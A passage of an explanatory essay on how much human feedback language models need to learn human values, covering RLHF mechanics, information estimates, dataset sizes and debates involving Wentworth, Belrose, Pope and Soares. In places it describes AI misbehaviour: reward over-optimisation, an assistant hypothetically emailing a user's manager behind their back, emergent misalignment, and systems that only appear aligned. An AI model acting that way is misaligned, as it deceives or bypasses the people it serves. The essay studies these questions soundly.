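# Data efficiency of learning human values and common sense from feedback

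## What counts as feedback, and how much of it has been used

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on human feedback, which consists of answers that people write for the model to imitate and people's judgements of the model's own answers. There is much less feedback than text from the first stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made its InstructGPT models from an earlier model, GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, and OpenAI's labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

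Researchers disagree about why a small amount of feedback has such a large effect. Some think that human values, meaning what people care about and would endorse on reflection, are structured enough that a few judgements can identify them. The same might hold for common-sense judgements, the everyday verdicts shared by most members of a community on whether an act is kind, rude or harmful. Others think that the feedback teaches something much narrower than values. Weighing these positions requires knowing what the feedback consists of and how much of it has been used.

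### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Nobody labels this text as good or bad, and the resulting model continues text rather than responding to a user. Lambert (2026) gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then stray web text, including some about a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office, then stopped.

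Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Suppose someone tells the assistant that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A labeller writes a good reply, called a demonstration, and training makes each token of that reply more probable, given the prompt. After training on thousands of demonstrations for many kinds of prompts, the model answers people by default.

A labeller can also choose between replies that the model has produced. Lambert gives two for the panicking speaker. Response A warmly acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and a couple of points to remember, and recommends rest. Response B bluntly says that the speaker will be fine and should practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Picking A over B counts as one comparison. Comparisons suit tasks in which people recognise good work more easily than they produce it. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement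 Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used them to teach simulated robots movements that no person could demonstrate.

To extend a few hundred thousand comparisons to new prompts, developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, its score. They usually build it from a language model, replacing the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs the score. One reason, given in *Llama 2* (2023), is that a reward model that knows less than the assistant might reward it for making things up. Preference fine-tuning then trains the assistant to give responses that score well. A newer variant, direct preference optimisation, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

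Many current systems go through a further training stage in which an automatic check, such as a test that a piece of code must pass, replaces human opinion. This stage improves skill at mathematics and programming, but it has little to do with judgments such as whether a panicking speaker deserves a kind answer.

### How picks become scores

The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If response A has the score rA and response B the score rB, then

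P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring reply's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. So if the warm reply scores 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the formula predicts that the warm reply wins 73 comparisons in 100. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

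Training starts from the labellers' known picks and adjusts the unknown scores until the formula makes those picks probable. Each comparison adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability that the reward model gave to the response the labeller chose. If the warm reply already leads by 1, the penalty is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the penalty is 1.31 and the correction is larger.

This formula depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by giving the labellers' demonstrations an average score of 0. The Bradley-Terry model also cannot distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from strong disagreement. A 73% win rate for warmth might mean that everyone leans slightly towards it, or that 73 people in 100 strongly want warmth and 27 strongly want bluntness. The model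 gives the same gap of 1 in both cases.

With the scores in hand, preference fine-tuning maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ],

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π₀ the model before this stage and π the model in training. The subtracted term is the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the distance between two distributions it averages to). It charges the model for making a response more probable than it was at the start, and β sets the price.

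To see the effect of β, suppose there are only two possible replies, the starting model gives the warm and the blunt one equally often, and the warm one scores higher by 1. The best attainable π multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. At β = 1, the assistant gives the warm reply 73% of the time, as often as the labellers prefer it. At β = 0.2, it gives the warm reply more than 99% of the time. The developer's choice of β has turned a mild preference among people into a near-certainty in the model, with no new feedback. A reply that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score, so in this idealised form, preference fine-tuning only reweights replies the model could already give.

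*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the responses, and it keeps them close to those the reward model saw in training. In the paper's experiments, further optimisation improved the summaries at first and then made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

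### Three units

Sample efficiency is the performance gained per unit of feedback, so its measured value depends heavily on the unit. Papers mostly count examples, but one can also count tokens or bits.

Tokens measure how much text the training procedure handles, which can be far more than people supplied. Each of Meta's 1.4 million comparisons has two responses, averaging 234 tokens each, so the dataset contains about 660 million tokens of response text. The labellers wrote the prompts and chose between responses that the model had written.

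A bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so a comparison with two possible outcomes carries at most 1 bit. It carries less when labellers disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their training labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. The information that one verdict gives about another at that rate is

1 + 0.73 · log₂ 0.73 + 0.27 · log₂ 0.27 ≈ 0.16 bit.

At this rate, 33,000 comparisons carry about 5,000 bits, roughly as much as a hundred words of plain text. The bit counts here and below are calculated from published figures and are not themselves published results. The estimate depends on what we assume about how labellers reach their verdicts. If each comparison has a right answer and labellers make errors independently, 73% agreement implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, and a comparison carries about 0.36 bit.

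The figure of 33,000 from InstructGPT counts prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as separate data. Even a flawless ranking of nine responses carries only log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits, so the whole set contains at most about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes, which is tiny for a model with 175 billion parameters.

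Comparisons also vary widely in how much information they carry. Meta asked its annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose. On its safety data, the safety reward model predicted their choice 94.3% of the time when they called the response "significantly better", but only 55.3% of the time when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. By the same formula, the model's prediction conveys about 0.7 bit about a clear choice and less than 0.01 bit about a marginal one, so a thousand marginal comparisons may carry as much information as a dozen clear ones.

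Some feedback formats collect more information from each judgment. If annotators can express four degrees of preference in either direction, they have eight possible answers, so each judgment can carry up to 3 bits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset in which annotators also explained their choices in writing for 44% of the comparisons, and a sentence of explanation can hold much more information than the choice.

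Demonstrations carry even more information. Suppose, for illustration, that a written reply is 200 tokens long and that the pretrained model would have given each token a probability of one in four. Each token then carries 2 bits, so the reply carries 400 bits, as much as 2,500 comparisons at 0.16 bits each. On these assumptions, the 27,540 demonstrations used to train Llama 2 carry about 11 million bits, roughly fifty times the 225,000 bits carried by its 1.4 million comparisons.

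Much of that information is about wording, and a labeller's choice of "one practice run" over "a single rehearsal" has nothing to do with values. The bit count for comparisons, by contrast, is too low, because it covers only the verdicts and omits everything else people did to shape the result, including choosing the prompts and instructing the labellers. Neither total measures how much a model has learned about values, but they do show that 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons shouldn't be treated as equal amounts of feedback.

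### What developers have used

The smallest amount of feedback on record comes from Christiano and colleagues, who began with an untrained controller for a simulated robot. After they spent less than an hour comparing 900 pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, the robot could do backflips and land upright. On standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons, were mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of Qbert. Little feedback was needed because people only specified the goal, and the program worked out how to reach it through a very large number of trials, with feedback on less than 1% of them. So a little feedback can suffice without a pretrained model, at least when the goal is as simple as a backflip.

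Language tasks used more feedback. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which took labellers thousands of hours to make. Meta's inventory of public data lists 176,625 comparisons for OpenAI's summarisation set, so the two counts were evidently made differently. Stiennon and colleagues also trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy. At that rate, the last 56,000 comparisons added a little over 3 points.

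Meta's researchers set aside millions of third-party examples for supervised fine-tuning, got better results from their own smaller and cleaner set, and stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. LIMA, also from 2023, used only 1,000. When Meta's researchers checked 180 examples by hand, the model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they shifted their effort to collecting comparisons. The reward models trained on those comparisons were still improving with more data when collection ended.

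The most recent disclosed figures are larger again, but they count something different. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has 40 million preference pairs, on which human annotators worked with language models that follow human guidance. For the open model Olmo 3, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives the exact sizes of the public training sets, which are 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples and just under 260,000 preference pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks the pairs down. In 125,000 of them, a strong model wrote the "preferred" response and a much weaker model wrote the "rejected" one, so no one had to judge which was better. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations, half of them built on synthetic context. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), notes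 that earlier work used preference tuning mainly to bring models closer to human values, but it describes using contrasting pairs to improve reasoning, which is a capability rather than a value.

Developers still train models on human choices. Nvidia trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on synthetic safety data, the HelpSteer3 preference set, and part of a public collection of some 140,000 human preferences from the Arena website. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) draws on the same mixture. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), which is explicitly about norms, reports 195,123 preference examples in training and an annotated preference set of only 2,243 prompts.

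| Year | Work | Answers to imitate | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, simulated backflip | None | 900 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 123,169 Reddit posts with their writers' own summaries, about 5% held out | 64,832 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | About 13,000 prompts | About 33,000 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked responses |
| 2023 | *Llama 2* | 27,540 | 1,418,091 of Meta's own; 2,919,326 with public sets |
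| 2025 | *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models only | None | 40 million, 26 million of them curated |
| 2025 | *Olmo 3*, Instruct version | 2,152,112 | About 260,000, mostly made or judged by models |
| 2026 | *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 3,007,676 | 195,123 |

Closed laboratories do not publish the corresponding numbers for their current models, and the information that is public is old. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes a 2022 paper to describe how Anthropic handled its comparisons. Anthropic's labellers had recorded how strong each preference was, but the company dropped the weakest ones and treated the rest as equal. Its public datasets from that period hold about 166,000 comparisons. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the leading assistants of 2026 were trained on as many as a hundred times that number.

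The table shows how much feedback developers chose to use, which may be more than the task required. A company with money will keep collecting feedback while accuracy is still rising slowly, and a good result from a million comparisons doesn't show whether ten thousand would have been enough.

### Knowing, predicting and acting

"The model has learned human values" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

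A model may be able to describe what people value, such as the reassurance and practical help that a frightened speaker needs. It might learn this from pretraining alone, since people often write about such things.

A reward model's job is to predict people's judgements, such as that a labeller will pick the warmer reply, and the results are good. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some of their labellers and tested them on others. Accuracy was 69.6% for the unfamiliar labellers and 72.4% for the familiar ones, while labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of this ability needs no feedback from the people being predicted. Meta asked GPT-4, which had not trained on Meta's comparisons, to pick the more helpful response. It matched the annotators 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63.2% for Meta's own reward model. But GPT-4 had been through OpenAI's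 feedback training, so its score does not isolate the contribution of pretraining.

Or the model may act on those values in new situations. For example, the assistant might be able to read and send the speaker's email, and could end the panic by quietly telling the speaker's manager to cancel. No labeller compared responses to that situation. Whether the assistant writes to the manager depends on how training changed its behaviour, and a high score for predicting which of two paragraphs of advice a labeller will pick is very little evidence of that.

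InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was more than 96% English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, so its instruction-following had generalized well beyond the examples. The same tendency led it to comply with explicit requests for toxic text, and its output was then much more toxic than GPT-3's. The labellers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and the model's behaviour reflected this. Ouyang and colleagues claim to have matched the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not any broader notion of "human values".

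Two questions remain. Do human values have enough structure that a few judgements determine many others? And does that structure explain the efficiency developers have seen, or is the efficiency due to what models had already learned in pretraining, or to a learning target much narrower than human values?

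## Two arguments that modest feedback is enough

People who think a modest amount of feedback can be enough give two reasons. On the selection view, the model already learned human values during pretraining, along with much else that people write about, and feedback only selects them. On the few-dimensions view, human values vary along few independent directions, so a few data points locate them, much as latitude and longitude locate a ship.

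Either claim could be true without the other. Even if human values were as intricate as English grammar, a pretrained model might have learned them, as it has learned grammar, and need only a little feedback to act on them. And if people's values differed only in how much weight they gave to five considerations, a simple program with no pretraining could estimate the weights from a few hundred answers, as long as someone measured the five considerations for it.

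### Values inside a predictive model

John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), which predates InstructGPT, sets out the selection view step by step. Wentworth, an alignment theorist, asked whether developers who simply kept scaling up the usual methods might end up with an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues human values, without having solved any deep problem. He thought this was plausible but unlikely.

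Wentworth imagines a computer model that simulates every molecule in some group of people. It could predict anything they would do, including whatever depends on their values, so the values must be in there somewhere. But nobody could use the simulation to tell an AI what to aim for, because the values are spread across the motions of countless molecules and nothing marks them out. Wentworth calls the way values are represented inside a model their embedding. Any good enough predictor of human behaviour contains human values, so the hard part is pointing to them (specifying their embedding) rather than learning them.

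The same applies to trees. A molecular simulation of a forest contains the trees but has no simple marker for them, while neural networks that learn only to predict, without labels, often have one. In some networks, "tree" corresponds to the activity of one artificial neuron, or to one direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several neurons' activity. Because this happens across many network designs and datasets, Wentworth looks for the explanation in the concept of a tree.

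His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners arrive at because it summarises what matters for prediction at a distance. The exact position of each cell in a tree makes no predictable difference to someone a hundred metres away, because noise in the air between them wipes out that information. The information that still matters at that distance is roughly what the word "tree" conveys. A network with limited capacity needs to form this kind of summary because it can't track every molecule, as a detailed simulation could.

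Wentworth argues that human values can be natural in this sense, even though they look like a poor candidate because they are a jumble of tendencies that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree is also a complicated product of evolution, yet the concept "tree" is natural. He thinks that "human" is natural in the same way, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. The concept of a human would then contain information that separates into parts, one of which is values. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt was about whether natural abstractions have the properties this step needs.

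If the embedding were simple enough, researchers might not need feedback. They could search the network for it and use what they found as the AI's target. Wentworth considered this reasonably plausible, but pointed out that nobody knows what kind of object to look for. Researchers can test a direction for "tree" by checking that it activates on pictures of trees, but they have no equally obvious test for human values.

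### Why noisy feedback might be better than precise feedback

In practice, developers use feedback to point the learner to the intended value, but feedback is always a proxy. It correlates with that value in the training data but can diverge from it elsewhere. Labellers get tired, misread replies and have their own habits, so a learner that fits their verdicts perfectly also learns their mistakes and habits.

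Wentworth's proposal relies on the feedback being poor. If the verdicts are noisy enough, they are consistent both with human values and with an exact account of how the labellers work. A learner without pretraining would have no reason to favour the values. But if the previous step holds, a learner that starts from a pretrained model already has a simple embedding of human values and can score well by using it, whereas it would have to build an account of the labellers' quirks from scratch. So the learner may use its model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy", in Wentworth's phrase, because that is the easiest way to predict the verdicts.

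This works only if the feedback is good enough that human values help predict it, but bad enough that the learner never does better by modelling the labellers. Wentworth warns that no feedback may meet both conditions, because he expects most training objectives to be so far from human values that even a little data exposes the difference. He hopes developers will try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, but this trial and error also favours systems that only appear to work.

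He gave this second step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded. Multiplying by the first step's 70% gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at perhaps half that, since the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody could reliably check that it was aligned. So the most detailed argument for the selection view comes from someone who expected the route to fail about nine times in ten. He still thought it worth attention because an AI pursuing a basically correct model of human values would be less likely than one pursuing a rough approximation to pass growing errors on to its successors.

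### How few comparisons selection might need

An idealised example shows why selection could need so little feedback. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with 1,000 equally likely ways of behaving towards users, one of which is what people want. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits of information. If labellers never erred and each comparison ruled out half of the remaining candidates, ten comparisons would be enough. Real labellers are noisier, so each comparison provides less information. At 0.16 bits per comparison, an estimate based on the agreement between OpenAI's labellers, 10 bits would require about 63 comparisons.

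That figure is a minimum. A standard bound on the chance that a wrong candidate fits the noisy verdicts best shows that 200 comparisons are enough to find the right one 99% of the time. Longer lists need few extra comparisons, because doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit. The minimum is about 125 comparisons for a million candidates and about 187 for a billion.

The example assumes that the wanted behaviour is on the list and starts out as likely as any other. If it starts with probability p, finding it takes log₂(1/p) bits, and if it isn't on the list, selection can't produce it. The example also assumes that every comparison splits the candidates evenly, that labellers' errors are random, and that training extracts all the information in each verdict. The even split matters most. Suppose one candidate is considerate everywhere and another is considerate only in situations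 like those the labellers saw. Both fit every comparison equally well, so more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the size of Wentworth's window. Suppose the model already has a concept of kindness, which takes 10 bits to pick out, but the verdicts come from hurried labellers who favour long replies as well as kind ones. The model has no existing concept of that mixture, so specifying it takes 100 bits more. Kindness and the mixture give different verdicts on 2% of comparisons. An ideal learner weighs the extra length of an explanation against how much better it fits the verdicts. Each comparison on which the two differ moves the learner towards the mixture by 0.66 bits on average, or 0.013 bits when averaged over all comparisons. Kindness is therefore the better explanation for roughly the first 7,600 comparisons, and the mixture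 is better after that.

All of these quantities are invented, and changing any of them would move the crossover. But the example shows that, on Wentworth's version of the selection view, a modest amount of feedback can be better than a large amount. This learner would learn kindness from a few hundred comparisons, but would learn the labellers' habits if the same people provided a million. If Wentworth is right, developers who keep collecting comparisons as long as the reward model's accuracy rises may be collecting too many.

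### What Wentworth later claimed

Wentworth later narrowed his position and conceded that the 2020 essay had explained it badly. He endorses the claim that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields or arbitrary collections of atoms. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. He thinks, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation are more likely candidates than "human values" as a whole, but allows that even these might be natural only in a world made up mainly of human minds.

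This affects how much feedback is needed. If values are natural, feedback only has to identify one concept the model already has. If only their inputs are natural, the model has concepts such as "promise", "pain" and "stranger", but feedback must still teach it how people weigh them against each other. That is much easier than starting from raw text, but it could take far more than 10 bits. Wentworth has agreed that human values are simpler to express in the features a model learns in pretraining than in raw data, so a learner with those features needs fewer examples. This argument still works if only the inputs are natural, but it doesn't establish how many fewer examples are needed, and the 70% applies to the earlier, stronger claim.

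A commenter's reply restores part of the claim given up in that retreat. Almost any intelligent species would form the concept of a sphere, while very few would think of the shape of a human body on their own. But any species that dealt with humans would soon have a shorthand for that shape. Human values may likewise be neither simple nor universal, yet still be represented in every good model of human society. Language models are like the species that deals with humans, since people wrote most of what they learn from. This weaker kind of naturalness is enough for the selection view.

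### Morality before power

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more optimistic in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes (2023) notes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Part of their case is a short argument that values are easy to learn. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a critical reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the argument's main steps.

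Belrose and Pope observe that almost everyone in a society shares and understands its values. Science can become arbitrarily complex because people divide the work and nobody has to know all of it. But every child has to pick up values within a few years, so values must be fairly simple. They therefore expect an AI to learn values early, before it learns anything that would make it dangerous. An AI that learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it became more powerful. They add that language models are already very capable of judging the morality of complex actions.

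In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this conflates two claims. He wrote that it was never in dispute that an AI will be able to work out what humans want. The hard part is whether it will care, and he expects that by default it won't. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread their argument, which was about the order in which an AI learns things and how easily training can make values the basis of its decisions. He wrote that human values are easy features to "learn / internalize / hook up to decision making", so an AI that grows steadily more capable would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation.

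Pope's answer clarifies what he and Belrose meant, but most of the argument now depends on the word "internalize", and the observation about children gives it little support. Children adopt the values around them quickly partly because they are born wanting much of what adults want. The forum reply imagines a child of another species, born to enjoy sorting pebbles. Rewards might teach it to speak our language without making it care any less about pebbles. The same critic agrees that a smart AI will find human values easy to understand, and guesses that a full description of them would take up less than a gigabyte. So both sides accept that the AI will know what humans value, but they disagree about how much it takes to make it act on that knowledge. Only experiments that change what a model does can settle this, because a test of what it knows would give the same result whichever side is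 right.

The essay also draws on both views. Its claim that children can learn values quickly is about how simple values are, while its claim about the order of learning is a version of the selection view. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, since a model could learn complicated values early just because so much of its training text is about them.

Recent restatements rely less on theory and more on how language models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) claims that intent alignment, roughly an AI's trying to do what its users mean, is "basically happening". It describes current models as very nice and somewhat naive, like an extremely clever twelve-year-old, whereas the classic worry was that training on proxies would produce systems with values no human shares. It also asks why models should suddenly start thinking about taking over if they never have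 so far, even though their training data is full of the idea. This argument rests on experience up to late 2025, so whether it still holds depends on how models have behaved since. It also says little about how much feedback was needed to produce this behavior.

Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* criticizes the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The essay accepts this as a point of logic but calls it misleading about the systems people are building. This position suits the selection view, which allows that a brilliant machine with alien goals is possible and only needs it to be an improbable result of training on human text. In the example of the 1,000 candidates, a candidate matters only to the extent that it starts out probable.

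Pretraining data can change those starting probabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI to the pretraining data made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

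This supports the selection view's premise that much of a model's character is in place before anyone gives feedback. But it also means the starting point won't always be favourable. If the wanted behaviour starts with a probability of 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, selecting it takes at least 21 comparisons rather than 63, but a bad batch of text can lower that probability and raise the number of comparisons needed. The text that mattered in this experiment was about how AI systems behave, so a model could know a great deal about human kindness and still expect AIs to be unkind.

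### A bottleneck in human motivation

The few-dimensions view does not depend on pretrained language models. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for it from evolution. Evolution works by small genetic changes, which can adjust behaviour in useful ways only if motivation passes through a few narrow channels that genes can influence. If it does, comparatively few quantities drive the wide variety of things people want, and an observer can hope to infer them.

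The bottleneck post treats the inconsistency of human values as a good sign for teaching them to a machine, though many writers see it as a bad one. One would expect inconsistency if evolution had compressed many goals into a few signals and lost detail. Coherent values with a thousand independent parts would be much harder to learn. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers, which come from a few hours' work.

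A small example shows why the number of directions matters. Suppose that a reply's value depends only on its warmth and brevity, and that we know its score on each but not how people trade them off. Each possible trade-off corresponds to an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. When a labeller picks a long, warm reply over a short, blunt one, the choice rules out every angle on one side of a cutoff. A well-chosen comparison halves the remaining range, so seven reliable answers narrow it to less than 1 degree.

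Each further consideration adds another weight to estimate. Determining one weight to one part in a hundred takes about 6.6 bits, or at least 42 comparisons at 0.16 bit each. Ten weights therefore need about 415 comparisons, and a thousand need about 41,500. Developers have already collected well over that many. So existing datasets might be big enough even if values have a thousand dimensions, provided someone has already measured the right considerations.

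### Recomputing the 20 billion

The bottleneck post gets much more dramatic numbers from a theorem about apprenticeship learning that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. In apprenticeship learning, a program watches an expert act and tries to do as well, without being told what the expert is aiming at. The program knows k features of every situation, each scored between 0 and 1. A driving program might have features for speed and for distance from the car in front. The expert's reward at each step is a weighted sum of the features. The program doesn't know the weights, only that their absolute values add up to at most 1. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per step, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ).

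The program averages the discounted total of each feature over m demonstrations, then looks for a way of acting that produces the same totals. If all the totals match, so does the reward, whatever the weights are. The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the program's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than ε, provided that

m ≥ 2k / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2k/δ).

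The logarithm is the price of having all k averages accurate at the same time. The k in front comes from the way the proof adds up the errors in those averages. With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 (about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

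The post's "20 billion" samples come from the bottom right-hand figure, and its author thinks the task would be hopeless if it needed that many. Going from 1,000 features to 10 divides the requirement by 177, which the post gives as about 200. The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the theorem supports a much weaker conclusion than the one the post draws.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that a learner needs them, so the theorem can't show that values with 1,000 dimensions are out of reach. The post also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is an absolute amount of reward. At γ = 0.99 the total reward can be as high as 100, so the learner must come within 0.1% of the maximum. If it may lose 10% of the maximum instead, γ drops out of the formula, and the number of demonstrations that is enough falls to about 12,000 for 10 features and 2.1 million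 for 1,000.

The factor of 177 is itself fragile. The proof demands greater accuracy for each feature as the number of features grows, so that the errors stay small when combined. But since the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the reward can never be larger than the largest error in any one feature. A learner that simply keeps every feature's error below a fixed limit therefore needs only

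m ≥ 2 / (ε²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2k/δ),

without the k in front. With the 10% tolerance, that comes to about 1,200 demonstrations for 10 features and 2,100 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many features cost less than twice as many demonstrations.

This doesn't hold for comparisons. One demonstration gives the learner information about every feature, while one comparison gives at most one bit in total. The number of weights is therefore a better guide to how much comparison data is needed, and a hundred times as many weights did require a hundred times as much data. So the post is right that fewer dimensions make values easier to learn, but the theorem doesn't establish how much easier, and it assumes the learner already knows the features.

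The post also proposes a test that doesn't depend on the theorem. If values have few dimensions, predictions of people's judgements should improve quickly with the first comparisons and flatten early. For about ten dimensions, the author expects the flattening to start at around 150 comparisons. Anyone could check this against human data, and studies that measure the dimensions of preference are directly relevant.

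### From simple drives to adult values

The evolutionary half of the argument also has a gap, because a narrow channel between genes and behaviour limits the complexity of what people are born with, not of what they come to value after decades of experience. One commenter under the bottleneck post compared this to machine learning, where a network can learn complicated things from complicated data even when the rule that scores it is simple. He thinks human values aren't particularly simple, just small enough to leave some of the brain's spare capacity unused.

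Byrnes had raised the same difficulty for Belrose and Pope, who stress that innate human drives are simple. He suspects that the drives behind compassion and the like would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) to describe, and that nobody knows what those lines are. But a reward model learns the preferences of the adults who supply the comparisons, not their innate drives. In Byrnes's example of laughter, the innate part may involve hormones and poorly understood signals deep in the brain, while an adult's sense of humour involves puns, politics and events at work. A labeller who picks the funnier of two replies gives evidence about that sense of humour but very little about the innate part.

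In its replies to commenters, the bottleneck post narrows its claim to one about architecture. It argues that evolved creatures with limited resources, including humans, pass their goals through a narrow interface. Evolution doesn't settle whether what comes out also has few dimensions, so that has to be measured.

### The elephant objection

Another commenter under the bottleneck post pointed to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow topic, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly across many others. One direction in the model's internal activity, or a few, often controls this change. The commenter argued that if a single direction can turn a model from good to bad, the model's understanding of morality must occupy a very small space, and the morality in its training data presumably has a simple structure too.

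The reply was that such a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant". That doesn't mean someone could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single number. The number means something only to a system that already knows about trunks, tusks, herds and zoos. Similarly, the "goodness" direction shows how the model currently rates something on a scale it already has, but doesn't contain what makes things good. The number of directions a concept occupies in a trained model doesn't determine how many examples a mind needs to learn that concept.

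The first commenter largely accepted this. He agreed that the direction is a projection of the model's concept of goodness onto a line, and that the concept itself lies in the weights connecting that direction to everything else. But he argued that a decent approximation of goodness must take up less than about 8 gigabytes, because some of the models in question have 8 billion parameters, fit in about that much space, and also store a lot of other knowledge. He also restated his guess in terms of human judgements. If one could list possible actions and record how good people think each one is, he expected that fewer than ten patterns would explain most of the variation, with general goodness as the first. The post's author added that each pattern might need a long description, though not an unlimited one.

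The ceiling is a real constraint, but it is far too high for feedback to have supplied the concept. Suppose that goodness takes up only a thousandth of such a model, or 8 megabytes. That is 64 million bits, which would take 400 million comparisons to transmit at 0.16 bit per comparison. The comparisons behind InstructGPT carried about 5,000 bits. If the model has a rich concept of goodness, nearly all of it must have come from the text, the only source large enough.

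So the elephant objection turns this argument for the few-dimensions view into an argument for the selection view. A handful of comparisons can set a single number, and that number can have sweeping effects because pretraining has already built what it controls. The calculations with ten weights and a thousand likewise assumed that someone had measured warmth, brevity and the other features before the first comparison. In a language model, pretraining does that measuring. Finding few directions inside the model therefore shows how compactly the model has organised what it learned, but doesn't show how complex human values are. Independent support for the few-dimensions view would have to come from people's judgements.

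## Arguments that modest feedback cannot fix human values

According to the underdetermination view, modest feedback is consistent with many different values, so it can't ensure that a model learns the intended ones. People who hold this view can accept that pretraining gives a model a rich concept of goodness and that a few comparisons can change its behaviour dramatically. But they deny that those comparisons make the model pursue goodness rather than something else that would have received the same feedback.

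### Leaving one value out

The oldest argument for this view predates language models. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagines a machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies the request. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and each further condition leaves something else out. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality.

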